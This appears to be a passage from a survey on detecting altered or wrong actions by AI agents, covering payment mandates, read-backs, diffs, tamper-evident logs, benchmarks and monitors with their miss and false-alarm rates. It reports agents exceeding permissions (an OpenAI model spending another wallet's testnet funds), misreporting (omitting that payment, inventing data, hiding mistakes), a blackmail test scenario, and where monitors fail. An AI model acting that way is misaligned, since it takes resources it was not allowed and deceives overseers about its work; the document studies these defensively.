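It is hard to know which surrounding data matters. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines approvals for software deployment and coding agents. In 296 of 542 recorded sets of code changes, the approved file stayed the same while related files changed. A digest of the approved file alone would detect none of these changes. Asking the agent to list the related files is also unreliable, since it named five different sets for one task.

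### Payments approved in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed approvals to purchases by agents. Google developed it for payments in which the agent, merchant, wallet and payment provider may belong to different companies. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets passkey standards, explains that AP2 uses two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate describes what the user wants to buy, and the payment mandate describes how the user wants to pay.

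Both begin as open mandates, which contain limits such as a budget and the permitted payment methods. Once the purchase is final, they become closed mandates, which authorise a specific amount for a specific checkout. If the user is present, they can approve those final details. Otherwise, the agent can authorise the closed mandate within the limits the user set earlier.

The protection then stops only actions that fall outside those limits. If a mandate allows up to 1,500 euros for any registered supplier, a payment of 1,499 euros to the wrong registered supplier satisfies it. Kodathala and colleagues cite an analysis in which Aviv and colleagues argue that valid signatures on the mandates don't guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user intended.

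Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference software, version 0.2.0, and it rejected every attempt to change the payee, the currency or the amount beyond the signed limits. They found two weaknesses outside these checks. The sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same. The second weakness is that a budget limits total spending only if the developer records earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget can both pass even if their sum exceeds it.

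AP2 is still changing. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that in April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the alliance and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a way to prove to banks and merchants what the user authorised. At the same time, Google released version 0.2, which added payments without the user present.

EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is working on the problem of cumulative budgets. Its draft framework proposes a shared service where merchants, banks and other participants can look up what a consumer has authorised and update that record across several payments. The draft was open for public comment until 30 September 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, which also covers the draft, describes the agent payment protocols of Google,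 Mastercard and Visa as still in development.

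## How are changes found after the agent has written the data?

Approvals and mandates limit what an agent may submit, but the payment program or database can still store data that differs from what the agent submitted. To find such a change, a monitor has to look at the stored data.

The simplest way is a read-back, in which the monitor fetches the data after the write and compares it with what the agent should have written. For the invoice, the monitor retrieves the completed transfer from the bank and compares its account, reference and amount with those in the call the user approved. This end-to-end check catches the misplaced decimal point, the split payment reference and the malicious tool that sends the money to 9082, even if the program returned a success message.

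The monitor needs to read the data without relying on the tool that wrote it. A malicious payment tool can report that the money went to the intended account, 4417, when the bank's statement would list 9082. The monitor should read a file from disk instead of using the editor's copy in memory, and it should query a database for the row itself. For an API, it can request the record by its identifier. Some services answer from a temporary copy that lags behind the stored data, so checking too early may return the old value and cause a false alarm. The monitor also has to put the intended and stored versions into the same format before comparing them.

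A read-back usually comes too late to prevent the write. The harness can restore a damaged file from a copy, but it can't recall an email, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Many databases allow an earlier check, because they group changes into a transaction that becomes permanent only when the program commits it. The monitor can read the new values inside the transaction and cancel it if they are wrong.

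### One changed line and a rewritten document

Reading back the value the agent meant to change doesn't reveal damage elsewhere. For that, the monitor needs a before-and-after comparison. It saves a copy B of the data before the action and a copy A afterwards, lists the differences D(B, A), and compares them with the set P of changes the task calls for. It raises an alarm if

D(B, A) ≠ P.

A difference in D but not in P is an unwanted change, while one in P but not in D is a change the agent failed to make.

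Suppose a user asks the agent to correct the train fare in a company's small ledger from 62.40 to 64.20 euros. The agent makes the correction by rewriting the whole file.

| Date | Expense | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Print shop | Office | 84.00 | 84.00 |
| 5 March | Supplier, INV 2041 | Materials | 1,250.00 | 1,250.00 |
| 9 March | Train | Travel | 62.40 | 64.20 |
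| 10 March | Hotel | Travel | 210.00 | 210.00 |
| 12 March | Paper | Office | 31.50 | 13.50 |

Reading back the train fare finds no error. The before-and-after comparison lists two changed lines, and since the user asked for only one, a simple program can flag the paper line. False alarms are rare because no other line should have changed, unless a colleague edited the ledger at the same time. A database or file system that records who made each change can distinguish the colleague's edits from the agent's.

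The monitor can compare only the data it copied. If an API returns only some fields of a customer record, the monitor can't compare the others. The monitor also can't tell from a copy of the ledger whether the agent emailed the ledger to someone.

Now suppose the user starts again from the original ledger and asks the agent to split it into one file per category. All five lines disappear from the ledger and reappear in three new files. The list of differences contains every line, so a hotel bill that has changed from 210.00 to 120.00 doesn't stand out.

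The monitor can still check what the split should have preserved. The new files should contain five entries that add up to 1,637.90 euros. With the wrong hotel bill, they add up to 1,547.90. But the count and the sum would both be correct if the agent swapped the train and hotel amounts, or put the hotel bill in the office file.

### Undoing an edit to test it

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests such rewrites without a known correct result. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with its inverse. For example, one instruction is to split a ledger by category, and its inverse is to merge the files in date order. If the model does both correctly, it recovers the original content, so the original document serves as the reference copy.

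The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and textile patterns. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten pairs of edits. Each environment also contains related documents that the edits don't require, as a real work folder would. One accounting environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The ten edits in that environment include splitting the ledger by category, converting the amounts to euros and reformatting it for other bookkeeping software.

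Let s be the original document, M the model, and x→ and x← the two instructions. The model first produces t = M(s; x→) and then ŝ = M(t; x←). The second step runs in a new session, so the model can't copy anything from the original. The score is sim(s, ŝ), where 1 means the two documents have the same content.

Laban and colleagues compute the score using a parser they wrote for each domain, which converts a document into structured data. A recipe becomes a list of ingredients with quantities and units, a list of steps and a list of tips. The ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot.

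In one round trip with the small ledger, the model changes the hotel bill and drops the paper entry while splitting the ledger. It then merges the files without another mistake.

| Expense | Original | After the split | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print shop | 84.00 | 84.00, office file | 84.00 |
| Supplier, INV 2041 | 1,250.00 | 1250, materials file | 1250 |
| Train | 62.40 | 62.40, travel file | 62.40 |
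| Hotel | 210.00 | 120.00, travel file | 120.00 |
| Paper | 31.50 | Missing | Missing |

The parser reads 1,250.00 and 1250 as the same amount. Three of the five entries match, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6 if every entry has equal weight (a simplification of the real scoring).

Laban and colleagues also separate deleted content from altered content. They first calculate coverage, the number of entries still present divided by the original number, which here is 4/5 = 0.8. The loss from deletion is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the loss from alteration is coverage minus the score, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The total loss is 0.4.

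### A quarter of the score lost in 20 edits

The main experiment runs ten round trips in a row, each starting from the result of the last, for a total of 20 edits. It covers 19 models. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the three best models and for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the comparison. The last column gives the share of runs in which the score fell by ten points or more in at least one round trip.

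| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models, all from early 2026, lost an average of 25% of the content by this measure, and all 19 models together lost half. The score is weighted differently in each domain and the losses were uneven, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the lines in every document were wrong. Sudden large losses made up 81% to 86% of the three best models' total loss. Many other round trips were almost perfect, so a user who checked a few edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

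The better models also made errors that are harder to notice. In the two weakest models, deletions caused 70% to 73% of the loss, and a shrinking document is easy to notice. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletions caused only 22% to 27%. Most of their errors were wrong content in a document of about the right length.

Losses depended heavily on the material. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98 on Python code after 20 edits, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.2, the hardest operations included splitting and merging documents and sorting content into categories. Scores were also lower on longer documents. In five domains where Laban and colleagues varied the length, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

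Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic harness that could read, write and delete files and run Python. All four did worse with it than when they wrote out the new document directly, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with the harness and 71.5 without it. A program can move ledger entries without retyping them, but the models still wrote many of the files by hand, partly because the benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do alone. The harness required the model to write something before finishing, but didn't require it to compare the result with the original. Laban and colleagues don't claim that a more carefully designed harness would fail in the same way.

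### Why a general similarity score misses the damage

Writing 52 parsers takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether general measures could replace them. They compared the parsers' scores on 9,851 results with those of several alternatives, including character-by-character similarity, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) and a language model that judged whether the two documents were equivalent.

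GPT-5.4 was the best judge, with a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser's scores. In about half of the cases, the result was within 20% of the original's length, so length alone was little help in detecting changes. The correlation in those cases fell to 0.47. Based on the squared correlations, the judge's ranking accounted for about 40% of the variation in the parser's ranking across all cases, and about 22% in the cases of similar length.

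Character comparison penalised harmless reformatting. Embeddings and language model judges gave scores that were too high, because a ledger with one wrong amount looks almost exactly like the correct one. A monitor that relies on such a judge would tend to miss the altered hotel bill.

These correlations use the parser's score as ground truth, and some disagreement may come from the weights that Laban and colleagues chose. A judge could reasonably penalize a missing cooking tip less than the parser does. The weights are a less plausible explanation when the parser gave a low score and the judges missed the problem, because those documents looked alike but contained consequential errors. The judges also had an easier task than a live monitor would, since the two documents were supposed to be the same.

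### What the benchmark leaves open

The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, and later models probably lose less. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 points in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

Some features of the benchmark make the scores look better than they should. A language-model review of 12,409 individual edits found that the models had attempted only part of the instruction in 16.7% of them, and a half-finished edit is easier to undo. Many environments also have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the experiment repeats some. Repetition is easier for the models, and GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher when it repeated a single edit than when the edits varied. While preparing the benchmark, Laban and colleagues also repaired or removed some edits on which both of their test models had failed. They had to eliminate edits that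 couldn't be undone, but they may also have removed some that were merely difficult.

The experiment measures how errors accumulate when nobody intervenes, but few people would let a model edit a document 20 times without looking at it. Someone who restored a good copy after each large loss would end up with a much better document.

Undoing an edit also works better as a test than as a live monitor. A monitor could ask a model to reverse each edit on a copy of the document, but a bad result wouldn't show whether the edit or the reversal had failed. If only the reversal failed, the monitor would raise a false alarm. After one edit and reversal, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had lost at least ten points.

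Recovering the original exactly doesn't prove the edit was correct either. A model that returns the ledger unchanged gets a perfect score. If it converts euros to dollars by dividing by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, and then multiplies to reverse the edit, it recovers the original amounts even though every dollar amount was wrong. Many ordinary edits also have no inverse. Nobody can recover a long report from its summary, and "make this letter friendlier" has many acceptable results.

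For live monitoring, the parser is more useful than the reversal. After the category split, a program can parse the three new files, pool their entries and compare them with the original ledger. It would find the wrong hotel bill and the missing paper without needing a model to merge the files. If the original ledger lists each expense's category, the program can also check whether the hotel is in the right file. Someone has to specify in advance what the edit must preserve, which is possible for a category split.

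### What an agent leaves out of its report

The agent's closing report is readily available, but it can be wrong or incomplete. An agent may report success after a failed call simply because it received a misleading message. In other cases, the agent's own records contradict its report or contain something important that the report omits.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that OpenAI described such a case on its Alignment Research Blog. On 26 June 2026, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype. The task included deploying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) to the Ethereum test network Sepolia. Deployment requires a fee. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had provided no funded wallet and had not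 allowed the model to spend from any wallet it found.

The model checked 362 addresses that it could control through publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough test currency and paid from it. Its reasoning log contains the question "But using public known key/funds ethically?" and the conclusion that the money was worthless and effectively abandoned. The model left both the account and the payment out of its final report. The test currency has no market value, but as OpenAI pointed out, the model had relied on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the owner's permission.

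A monitor that checked only the claims in the final report could have missed this omission, because the work was apparently complete and a read-back would have found the contracts on Sepolia. Finding the omission required a record of every action and a list of the accounts the model was allowed to use. The record existed, since blockchains publicly list the account that pays for each transaction, but OpenAI found the incident only on 25 September, 91 days later. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* attributes the discovery to an expansion of OpenAI's internal monitoring that month.

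Reports can also contain invented data. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* summarises OpenAI's September disclosures, which include a model that couldn't retrieve earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. If the model had written those figures to a spreadsheet, a read-back would have matched, but comparing them with the logged tool results would have shown that no source had supplied them. In another of these cases, several instances of a model in training added instructions to their task summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

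In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI gave pretending to complete a task as an example of the most common failures. Training its o3 model reduced the share of tests with covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the lower rate may not hold in ordinary use.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

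*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions and scores each for overreach and deception. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope, for example by using resources it wasn't meant to use. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user.

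Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if someone had applied it.

The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive their users. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting cases. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's, and companies shared the remaining two anonymously. The finding about logs is also biased, because an agent that erased every trace would be unlikely to appear in any catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed more severe incidents or not reported them.

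Logs help detect changes only if someone reviews them. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic could audit 141,006 evaluation runs only because it had kept the records, and it began the audit only after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

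### Records the agent can't change

A log provides independent evidence only if the agent can't write to it or choose what it records. If the agent keeps its own log, it can enter "hotel, 210.00" after storing 120.00. The harness, the database or the payment service should write the log and store it where the agent can't access it.

An outside record can survive after the original is deleted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an investigation of about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The pages were gone by then, but researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history.

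Even a log outside the agent's reach may be open to an administrator or an intruder. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by linking each entry to the ones before it. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the entries, H the digest function and h₀ a fixed starting value. For each new entry, the logging program computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the log of the ledger edit has three entries:

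| Entry | Content | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The harness opened the ledger | h₁, from h₀ and e₁ |
| e₂ | The file system stored the hotel bill as 120.00 | h₂, from h₁ and e₂ |
| e₃ | The agent reported that all amounts were unchanged | h₃, from h₂ and e₃ |

If someone later changes 120.00 to 210.00 in the second entry, h₂ and h₃ both change. An auditor who has kept the original h₃ recalculates the chain and finds that the new h₃ doesn't match. To find which entry changed, the auditor also needs saved copies of the earlier digests.

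The saved copy has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. Someone who controls the whole log can change the second entry and recompute every digest after it, and the new chain will be consistent. Cutting off the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. Comparing the log with a copy of h₃ held by an outside party reveals both changes. The logging program could send the latest digest to another organisation every few minutes, but changes made before the next one is sent could still go unnoticed.

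An intact chain proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the outside party received the digest. It can't prove that the log is complete, because an action that bypassed the logging program has no entry. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway solves this problem for payments because only the gateway holds the credentials, so it can log every payment.

An intact chain doesn't prove that an entry is true, either. The third entry in the example accurately records a false report. It becomes useful evidence when an auditor compares it with the second entry, which came from the file system and contradicts it.

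Sometimes all the records agree and the write is still wrong. If the planted email leads the model to pay account 9082, the read-back matches, every digest is correct, and the agent truthfully reports the account it paid. The error appears only when someone compares the account with the supplier register.

Once someone has made that comparison, an investigator can search the log for other payments to 9082 and find the email the agent read before making them. If the harness had logged 4417 and the bank had recorded 9082, the investigator would know that the number changed between the harness and the bank, and would not need to examine the model or the email.

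## Do methods built for fixed formats work on free-form actions?

Only some methods built for fixed formats work on free-form actions, because those actions meet only some of the conditions the methods rely on. Checks on a supplier's account number work because the number has a known format, only one value is correct, and someone holds a trusted copy of it. The email that confirms the payment to the supplier is a free-form action, like most document edits and shell commands, and could be worded correctly in thousands of ways.

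| Method | What it needs | API call | Shell command | Document edit | Email body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Check digits inside the value | For values such as IBANs | Rarely | Only for such values in the text | Only for such values in the text |
| Exact comparison | One correct text, known in advance | Yes, for accounts and amounts | Only against the emitted command | For one specified change, not a rewrite | Only for facts such as the amount |
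| Digest | A copy of the finished text | Yes, in canonical form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allowlist | A list of acceptable values | Yes, for recipients and accounts | For programs, domains and packages | For which files may change | Only for links and similar values |
| Parser comparison | A grammar that gives each text one meaning | Yes | Yes, with the right shell's parser | For ledgers and code, not prose | No |
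| Provenance | A source for each value and a rule about which sources count | Yes, for copied or calculated values | For file names and addresses | For copied figures | For quoted facts |

The evidence behind this table is indirect. It comes from what each method needs and from tests on other material, not from running an account-number detector on emails.

Many entries are partial because free-form actions usually contain some fixed values. A command that downloads a program includes a domain, and the harness can check that domain against a list even though no list could contain every safe command. Qu and colleagues describe the same limit in Progent, where developers write rules for each tool's arguments. The rules give firm guarantees, but only about what they cover. A rule that allows emails only to registered suppliers blocks emails to anyone else but doesn't restrict what an email says.

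Parser comparison worked well on shell commands in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it only checks whether the executed command matches the emitted one. An agent can move a file with one command, or copy it and then delete the original. These parse differently, even though both do what the user wanted.

### An unaltered email and a correct email

A digest detects changes to a finished email just as it detects changes to a payment call. If a program adds a sentence to the approved text before it reaches the mail server, the digest no longer matches. It also stops matching if a mailing list adds a harmless footer.

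A digest can't help determine whether the email does what the user asked, because the request and the email are different texts with different digests even when the agent has done everything right.

Suppose the user wants the email to confirm the payment and say that the company still disputes the delivery charge. A correct email might read: "We paid invoice INV 2041 on 5 March. The amount was 1,250 euros. We still dispute the delivery charge." A program can take the recipient from the address field, extract the invoice number, amount and date from the text, and compare all four with the payment record.

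| Change to the email | Result of comparing the four values |
|---|---|
| The recipient's domain gains an extra letter | Caught |
| 1,250 becomes 12,500 | Caught |
| "5 March" becomes "March 5th" | No alarm, if the program converts dates to one format |
| The email adds "We will buy all our spare parts from you" | Missed |
| The sentence about the delivery charge disappears | Missed |
| "We paid" becomes "We have not paid" | Missed |

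Searching for required words doesn't reliably show whether a free-form message keeps the user's meaning. If the user wants to object to a delivery charge, a program that requires "dispute" and "delivery charge" would accept "We no longer dispute the delivery charge" and reject "We still object to the delivery fee".

A company can avoid the problem for routine messages by using a template. If the harness fills in the invoice number, amount and date and the model can't change the other words, the email has only one correct text and exact comparison works again. A reply to a supplier's complaint can't come from a template, so checking it requires judging its meaning.

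### Fixed rules and a language model on the same runs

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested both kinds of check on the same simulated customer support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case on, and writes a reply. Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time into correct runs, so he knew which runs were faulty and where.

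The rule checker lists values from the request and earlier tool results. It flags wrong amounts, missing steps, and identifiers that aren't on the list. The other checker was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model from 2024, which was given the whole run and told to check every step.

| Fault (50 runs each) | Caught by the rules | Caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented product identifier | 50 | 50 |
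| Refund of the wrong amount | 50 | 50 |
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 50 |
| Agent stops too early | 50 | 48 |
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0 | 9 |

Neither check flagged any of 100 correct runs. The rules missed all 50 invented promises because none of them checks the reply's wording. The language model was given the wording but still missed 41. One reply claimed, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The model judged all six steps correct and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 92%.

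Its nine catches also came mostly from one of Mohammadi's four invented promises. The model caught the one offering a voucher all eight times, and the other three only once in 42 runs. Four promises and one small model can't establish how well language models detect false promises in general, but they show that a model can check every tool call correctly and still overlook the email-like part of the same run.

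A missing rule is sometimes easy to add. Mohammadi wrote one that required the tools to be used in a fixed order, and it caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging any correct scripted run. But when a language model replaced the script in operating the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. The scripted agent always takes the same route, while a model may take a different one and still reach the right result.

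Provenance tracking has the same limit. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) divide arguments into derivable ones, such as an email's recipient, which should come from the request or earlier results, and generative ones, such as the email's body, which the agent is supposed to compose. Their method does not check the provenance of generated text, and they say that detecting faults in it requires other safeguards.

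### Checking whether an action serves the task

Task-alignment checks test whether an action contributes to what the user wants, so they don't need a correct text to compare it with. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract the user's instructions from the conversation. The model then scores each later instruction or tool call from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each user instruction. If a tool call's scores add up to zero, Task Shield stops the call and tells the agent why.

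In one Task Shield example, the user asks the agent to email Alice about a meeting, and the agent addresses the email to Bob. The call fails the check because it doesn't contribute to the user's request. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield reduced the attack success rate from 47.69% to 2.07%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 73.20% of its tasks with Task Shield, compared with 69.07% without it.

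The scoring is better suited to catching actions unrelated to the task than small changes. An email that confirms the payment but adds an unwanted promise still contributes to the user's request, so it could get a positive score. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could design text to mislead the scoring model.

A later test found far more false alarms than the AgentDojo results might suggest. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) collected 2,264 steps taken by agents that operate computers through the screen. Three people judged each step, and 1,000 deviated from what the user wanted. Ning and colleagues adapted Task Shield to these agents and compared it with their own method, DeAction. The false alarm rates below were calculated from the catch rates and precision they report.

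| Model doing the checking | Task Shield: caught | Task Shield: false alarm rate | DeAction: caught | DeAction: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.0% | 53% | 63.3% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 41% | 74.0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.8% | 66% | 86.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 73.6% | 37% | 76.8% | 7% |

DeAction first uses a model to check whether the step is clearly necessary for the task, and allows it if so. For any other step, the model checks the screen for planted instructions, determines what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the request. The model receives a short written summary of the earlier steps, which led to better judgments than the raw screenshots did.

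More than half of the deviating steps followed planted instructions, and Ning and colleagues found these the easiest to detect. Steps where the agent made its own mistake were harder to detect. A wrong sentence in an otherwise appropriate email is closer to the agent's own mistakes, so the catch rates in the table are probably too high for it.

A false alarm from DeAction usually does less harm than blocking the task would, because the agent receives an explanation and can propose another step. In live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent eventually corrected 78% of those. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, successful attacks fell from 60% to 6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 42.9% to 40.7%.

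### Language models that compare the request with the action

A simpler approach is to show a language model the request, the history and the proposed call, and ask whether the call is right. She et al. ran such a judge on 11 models and compared it with ProvenanceGuard, which checks in stages whether the tool fits the current subtask, whether the derivable arguments have a source, and whether the request leaves room for a different action.

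| Test set | Check | Faulty runs missed | Correct or successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Single question | 44.3% | 10.9% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | ProvenanceGuard | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench | Single question | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| WorkBench | ProvenanceGuard | 18.7% | 13.0% |

In most of the faulty runs from Agent-SafetyBench, the agent acts on an incomplete request instead of asking what the user meant. ProvenanceGuard has a stage specifically for this failure, which helps explain the large improvement. The false alarm rate on Agent-SafetyBench is based on only 34 correct runs. On WorkBench, some flags on successful runs may be justified, because an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request meant.

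The averages hide large differences between models. With a single question on WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the faulty runs but flagged 45.2% of the successful ones. GPT-4.1 missed 64.8% and flagged 15.3%. Choosing a judge by catch rate alone would favour GPT-5, which would interrupt almost half of the tasks that were going well.

Anthropic uses a model-based judge in Claude Code, where auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier meant to stop dangerous actions the user didn't intend. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the mode is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

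The website gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own error rates for a two-stage system. The full system flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of the real calls and missed 6.6% of the 52 actions. The second stage therefore removed most of the false alarms but caused more misses.

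An outside stress test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, had much worse results. It used 128 scenarios based on routine server maintenance, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs. The requests varied in precision and in how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unacceptable actions and flagged 19.8% of the acceptable ones.

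Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the last tier of checks, which account for 51 of the test's 115 misses. Auto mode still missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach that tier. The scenarios deliberately covered unclear requests, and another Claude model supplied the labels, with some human verification, so the overall miss rate of 81.0% doesn't describe ordinary use. The 52 incidents that Anthropic already knew about don't represent ordinary use either.

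Judging whether an agent has finished its task is also difficult. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claimed success although the stored data showed they had failed. It measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen other case; guessing gives 0.5. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, none of five language model judges exceeded 0.65, and they appeared to rely on how confident the agent's closing message sounded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Its scores could help decide which runs a person should review first, but they don't prove that a database contains the right value.

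A judge's findings must also reach the component that decides on the action. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected fault in 125, but the developers had connected the gate to crashes and fixed tests and not to these notes. The gate's failure to flag any conversations was therefore due more to this wiring mistake than to the model's inability to recognise faults.

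### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A monitor can also look inside the model for signs of a wrong action before any text appears. As Zenity Labs explains, each layer of a language model turns its input into several thousand numbers, called activations. A detector learns which activation patterns precede bad behaviour. In principle, it doesn't need a correct email for comparison or a written statement of the model's plan.

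Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, tested this idea in three ways on models its post doesn't name. The first test compared a normal model with one deliberately trained to misbehave. The average difference between their activations separated the two models perfectly on held-out examples from the same set of prompts. But the detector had learned to tell the models apart rather than to predict what a model was about to do. It didn't react when the researchers made the normal model begin its answer with harmful advice, or when they pressured it to misbehave in an agent task.

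The second test used 500 questions about medicine, law and security, each with a subtly harmful answer. The researchers gave the model the first 15% to 55% of the harmful answer and let it continue. A small classifier then predicted from the model's activations whether it would carry on or correct itself. Always predicting a correction would be right about 76% of the time, and the classifier was only about five percentage points more accurate. Its AUROC was 0.80.

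Most of that signal disappeared when the subject changed. A classifier trained on one field did not transfer usefully to another in five of the six pairings. The field itself could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations (AUC 0.999), so the classifier was probably relying partly on the topic.

In the third test, an AI assistant discovers that a company plans to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The activations associated with desperation rose as the story became more threatening. To see whether they predicted blackmail, the researchers wrote two versions that were identical for 12,704 tokens and then diverged. The activations were also identical up to that point, so the detector could not predict which way the story would go before the versions diverged.

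Adding the desperation pattern to the model's activations raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%, but most of this increase came from disturbing the model at all, rather than from the desperation pattern specifically. A random pattern of the same size raised the rate to 17%, and patterns for unrelated subjects such as cats and geography also raised it.

Zenity Labs concludes that developers have to train a detector on the particular agent it protects and test it on other tasks. The company would benefit commercially from that conclusion, but the failed transfers support it. None of the three tests involved a changed argument or a false sentence in an email, so they don't show whether activations would reveal either.

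### False alarms for one altered write

A detector's catch rate means little unless it also rarely flags correct actions. Mohammadi shows this with a judge that received only the request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because it had no way to tell them apart. An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of all faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

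As with the banks' name checks, the problem grows when alterations are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes and one of them is altered. A detector that catches 98% of alterations and wrongly flags 1% of correct writes would produce, on average,

1 × 0.98 = 0.98 correct alarms

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 103 would be real. The median time with the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' approval study was 33 seconds. If a person spent that long on each alarm, the false ones would take 55 minutes.

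The published error rates can go through the same calculation. The false alarm counts below are rounded.

| Detector | Chance of catching the altered write | False alarms in 9,999 correct writes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's figures | 83% | 40 |
| DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking | 77% | 700 |
| Task Shield with GPT-5.1 Thinking | 74% | 3,700 |

These numbers are illustrative and can't be used to rank the detectors, because the test sets differ and none of them consisted of silent alterations. Many of the correct steps in Ning and colleagues' set also come from runs under attack, where more could trigger a detector than in ordinary work.

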